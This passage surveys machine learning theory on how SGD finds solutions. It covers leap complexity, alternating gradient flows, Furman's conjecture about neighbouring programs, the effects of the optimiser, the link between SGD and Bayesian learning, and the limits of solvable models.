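The leap of a target measures how large these jumps have to be. For each ordering of the target's products, we count how many new inputs each product introduces and take the largest count. The leap is the smallest such value over all orderings. For $z_1+z_1z_2z_3+z_2z_3z_4z_5z_6z_7$, the order written is optimal and gives counts of 1, 2 and 4, so the leap is 4. Without the middle product, the leap would be 6.

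Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a target with leap $k$ takes about $d^{\,k-1}$ steps, or about $d$ steps if $k=1$, when SGD uses one new example per step. With 100 inputs, and ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives:

| Target | Leap | SGD steps | Examples needed with fixed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1z_2\cdots z_6$ | 6 | $10^{10}$ | $10^{12}$ |
| $z_1z_2z_3 + z_1z_2\cdots z_6$ | 3 | $10^4$ | $10^{12}$ |
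| Full staircase up to $z_1z_2\cdots z_6$ | 1 | 100 | $10^{12}$ |

The last column gives a lower bound for methods with fixed features, such as lazy training. These methods gain nothing from the extra terms.

The target with the longest formula is the easiest to learn. So a theorem can't explain SGD's success by program length alone, even for targets this small. It also has to account for whether the program's intermediate results show up in the output, where training can detect them.

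In one experiment, the target was a sum of products of the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs out of 100. A network with 300 neurons learned the four products in that order, with long plateaus between the drops in loss. The plateaus were roughly as long as the conjecture predicts.

The proof covers less than the conjecture. It requires a two-layer network, normally distributed inputs, and products that each contain the previous one and add at least two to the leap count. It also replaces ordinary SGD with a procedure that trains one layer at a time and keeps the weights from growing too large. The conjecture itself excludes a few special choices of coefficients.

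For the program synthesis hypothesis, a bigger limitation is that the number of relevant inputs must stay fixed as $d$ grows. Abbe and colleagues describe a target with leap 1 that contains a linear term for every relevant input and a parity of many of them. SGD would quickly identify the relevant inputs but might still fail to learn the parity. The leap therefore measures how hard it is to find the relevant inputs, but not how hard it is to learn how to compute the output from them, which is most of what a program specifies.

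### Neurons that activate one at a time

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, bring several of these stagewise results into one procedure. It approximates the training of a two-layer network whose weights start close to zero:

1. At first every neuron is dormant, meaning that its weights are too small to affect the output noticeably.
2. Each dormant neuron turns towards the direction in which its output correlates best with the residual $r(x)$, the part of the target that the network doesn't produce yet. This correlation, $\mathbb{E}_x[f_\theta(x)\,r(x)]$ for a neuron with weights $\theta$, is called its utility. The higher the utility, the faster the neuron's weights grow.
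3. The first neuron whose weights reach size 1 becomes active.
4. The active neurons jointly reduce the loss until they can reduce it no further. This leaves a new residual, and the procedure returns to step 2.

Step 2 produces a plateau in the loss, followed by a sudden drop at step 4. For the two-weight network, the procedure predicts activation at times 1.04 and 3.11, close to the exact half-way times of 1.33 and 3.45. The relative error shrinks as the starting weights get smaller.

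Kunin and colleagues apply this to modular addition. They represent each number by shifting a fixed list of $p$ values round by that many places, and the network has to output the list for the sum. Any such list is a sum of waves. According to the theory, dormant neurons align with the strongest wave that the network hasn't learned yet. For neurons of the same size, halving a wave's amplitude makes the wait for it roughly eight times as long. Six neurons are enough to fit each wave.

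They tested this with $p=20$, waves of amplitude 10, 5 and 2.5, and 18 neurons. The network learned the waves in order of amplitude, and a simulation of the procedure closely followed gradient descent. According to their formula, the three drops remove 76, 19 and 5 per cent of the initial loss.

This explains why the network represents numbers with waves. However, Kunin and colleagues trained it on every pair of numbers, so their analysis doesn't explain why a network that sees 30 per cent of the pairs gets the others right. In the more usual encoding, where each number has its own input, all the waves have the same amplitude and the theory predicts no order among them. The partial proof by He, Wang and colleagues (2026) complements the theory here, because in their setting the random starting weights determine which frequency takes over in each neuron. Kunin and colleagues also simplify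 step 3 by letting a group of neurons activate together.

They have proved that the procedure matches gradient flow, in the limit of tiny starting weights, only for diagonal linear networks. These give each input its own pair of weights, like many copies of the two-weight network that share one loss. Even in these networks, training doesn't always add active neurons, because an active neuron can shrink back to zero and become dormant again. For a simplified transformer that learns to do linear regression from examples in its input, the procedure predicts that attention heads learn the directions of greatest variance first, which agrees well with experiments.

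Large networks often have smooth loss curves, which Kunin and colleagues suggest could be the sum of many small steps. Suppose a task has thousands of independent patterns with strengths 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. In the two-weight model, learning pattern $k$ takes time roughly proportional to $k$, and the pattern contributes $1/(2k^2)$ to the loss until it is learned. After $K$ patterns, about $1/(2K)$ of the loss remains, so doubling the training time roughly halves it. The suggestion is reasonable, but it means that a smooth curve can't be evidence against the theory, so a test would have to look for the individual steps inside the network.

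### Furman's conjecture about neighbouring programs

Furman offers a more general explanation of how training avoids trying every program. He conjectures that direct downhill paths connect programs with shared structure, and that simpler programs lie on the way to more complex ones. He starts from the loss being convex in the function, so a path that is straight enough in function space goes downhill all the way to a better function.

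Alternating gradient flows give a small example of what he has in mind. There are $2^{18}$, or 262,144, ways to divide 18 neurons into dormant and active ones. If neurons activate one at a time and never go dormant again, a run passes through at most 19 of these divisions.

But a downhill path isn't enough to make two programs neighbours. A wide network whose outgoing weights are all zero always outputs zero, whatever its incoming weights are. The incoming weights can therefore move to the values needed for a ten-bit parity without changing the loss, and raising the outgoing weights then lowers it. This path never goes uphill, but gradient descent has almost no chance of following it, because the slope doesn't indicate where the incoming weights should go.

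A useful definition therefore has to include how long training takes. But it would be circular to call two programs neighbours because training gets quickly from one to the other, and then explain the speed by their being neighbours. The conjecture needs a distance that depends only on the programs' structure, such as the number of parts that differ, and a claim about how training time grows with that distance. The leap already has this form, since anyone can calculate it from the target before training starts. A general version would also have to define the effective program and specify the data, because the slope depends on the data.

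One could test the conjecture by training some networks on a task A, then on a task B that adds one step to A. Other networks would first learn an unrelated task C, with a program about as long as A's, and then B. If the networks that started from A learned B no faster than those that started from C, this would count against the conjecture.

The addition network is a difficulty for the second half of the conjecture. It memorised its training pairs before moving to the much shorter trigonometric solution, so the more complex program came first. Furman could reply that the memorised table was never a step towards the trigonometric solution, which grew alongside it. That is plausible, but making the conjecture precise would require a definition of which programs in a network count as being on the path.

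### How much the optimiser matters

The conjecture concerns the parameter-function map. Furman thinks this map matters more than the choice of optimiser, step size or noise, because deep learning works across a wide range of these choices, if not always equally well. He also leans towards the view that the average loss explains both why training converges and which solutions it prefers, and that the noise in SGD explains neither. He calls this view somewhat controversial.

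The comparison between one weight and a product of two supports Furman, since only the map differed. Simon and colleagues reproduce another example, in which a network with 200 neurons learns to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and gathered around the three correct directions. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell. Both versions can represent the same functions, so the difference again comes from the map. *Grokking Can Be Steered* also gives Furman some support, since it found Clock-like scores under every learning rule it compared.

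On the other side, regularisation can change what a network learns as well as how fast it learns. Suppose we add weight decay to the two-weight network, with a penalty of $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}(a^2+b^2)$. The equation becomes

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-\gamma-u).$$

With $\gamma=1.5$, the pattern of strength 3 settles at 1.5 and the pattern of strength 1 disappears. The same penalty on a single weight would shrink both patterns by the same factor, to 1.2 and 0.4. So the weaker pattern disappears here only because weight decay is applied to weights that form a product.

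For larger networks, Simon and colleagues cite work in which optimiser settings affect how well a network generalises and how far it can be compressed. They also report that stronger noise from small batches increases the tendency to learn a few strong patterns first. Adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size for different weights, consistently beat plain SGD at training large language models, and nobody has a satisfactory explanation. Two papers from 2026 suggest that the optimiser may also affect how quickly the loss falls as models grow.

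Some of these choices matter less than they seem to. For example, doubling both the learning rate and the batch size while halving the number of steps often barely changes the path of training. But the effect on compression is a problem for Furman's premise. Compressed size is one of the few available stand-ins for program length, so a theorem about the length of learned programs probably has to account for the optimiser.

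### From Bayesian learning to SGD

Singular learning theory would apply directly to training if SGD behaved like a Bayesian learner. The usual argument that it might do so treats SGD as gradient descent plus random noise. In the idealised version, called Langevin dynamics, the noise has the same strength $T$ in every direction and at every point. If such a process runs for long enough, it visits weights in proportion to

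$$e^{-L(w)/T}.$$

With $T=1/n$ and a uniform prior, this is exactly the Bayesian posterior after $n$ examples.

Real SGD differs from this in at least two ways. First, its noise depends on the weights. If the data follow $y=6x$ exactly, every example has zero gradient at both $(2,3)$ and $(1,6)$, so SGD stops at whichever solution it reaches. Langevin dynamics would keep moving along the whole curve of solutions. Second, visiting all the solutions can take far too long. A barrier of height 18 separates the two branches of that curve, and crossing it takes time of order $e^{18/T}$, which is more than $10^{78}$ with ten examples.

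Theorists have tried to describe the noise of SGD more accurately. Simon and colleagues cite work that models SGD with stochastic differential equations and correctly predicts the trade-off between learning rate and batch size. They also cite a 2018 paper in which Chaudhari and Soatto argue that SGD performs a kind of approximate Bayesian inference but ends up moving in cycles in deep networks. If Chaudhari and Soatto are right, SGD's long-run distribution may differ from the one that Watanabe's theorems assume.

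A Bayesian learner and gradient flow may learn patterns in the same order but with different timing. Consider two weak patterns, of strength 0.3 and 0.1, in data with noise of variance 1. By the free-energy formula, a Bayesian learner includes a pattern once $ns^2$ exceeds about $\ln n$, which takes around 41 examples for the first pattern and 650 for the second. Gradient flow starting from $u_0=0.001$ learns half of the first pattern by time 9.5 and half of the second by time 23. The weaker pattern takes the Bayesian learner 16 times as many examples as the stronger one, but takes gradient flow only 2.4 times as long. An experiment that confirmed the order would therefore not show that SGD is Bayesian.

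A more modest approach uses the Bayesian quantity only to measure the network during training. Estimating the local learning coefficient at checkpoints, as described earlier, doesn't require assuming that SGD samples from the posterior. But the estimates don't explain why SGD reached those parameters, so the search problem remains unsolved.

### How far the solvable models reach

Simon and colleagues acknowledge the limits of these models. Deep linear networks have realistic interactions between weights but compute only linear functions, while lazy networks can compute non-linear functions but don't learn features. A few special cases, including the two-layer networks for modular addition, combine non-linear functions with feature learning, but there is no general framework. Simon and colleagues put a solvable model of deep, non-linear learning first on their list of open problems.

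Results from solvable models sometimes carry over only partly to realistic networks. For example, theorists have proved that the sharpness of the loss rises during the training of deep linear networks. Sharpness also rises in realistic networks, but there is no quantitative explanation for why.

Infinite limits are the other main tool, and the results depend on how one takes the limit. In a residual network, the layers' contributions add up, so theorists must shrink them as the depth grows. Dividing them by the depth makes the internal values change smoothly from layer to layer, while dividing by its square root makes the values change more like a random walk. Transformers scaled in these two ways reach qualitatively different solutions, and it isn't yet clear which limit matters more.

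Many theorists nevertheless believe that practical networks are noisy approximations to infinite ones, much as a weather model approximates continuous air with a grid. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and say that finding a general benefit of finite size that nothing else can provide would refute it. The hypothesis matters for program synthesis because, if it is right, a lack of room for long programs isn't why networks find short ones. Any preference for short programs then has to come from the training process or the data.

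The data may be the least realistic part of the solvable models. Abbe and colleagues assume that the input variables are independent of one another, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar. They leave other kinds of input to future work. Without a version of the leap for natural images, nobody can calculate whether recognising a car takes several small leaps or one large one.
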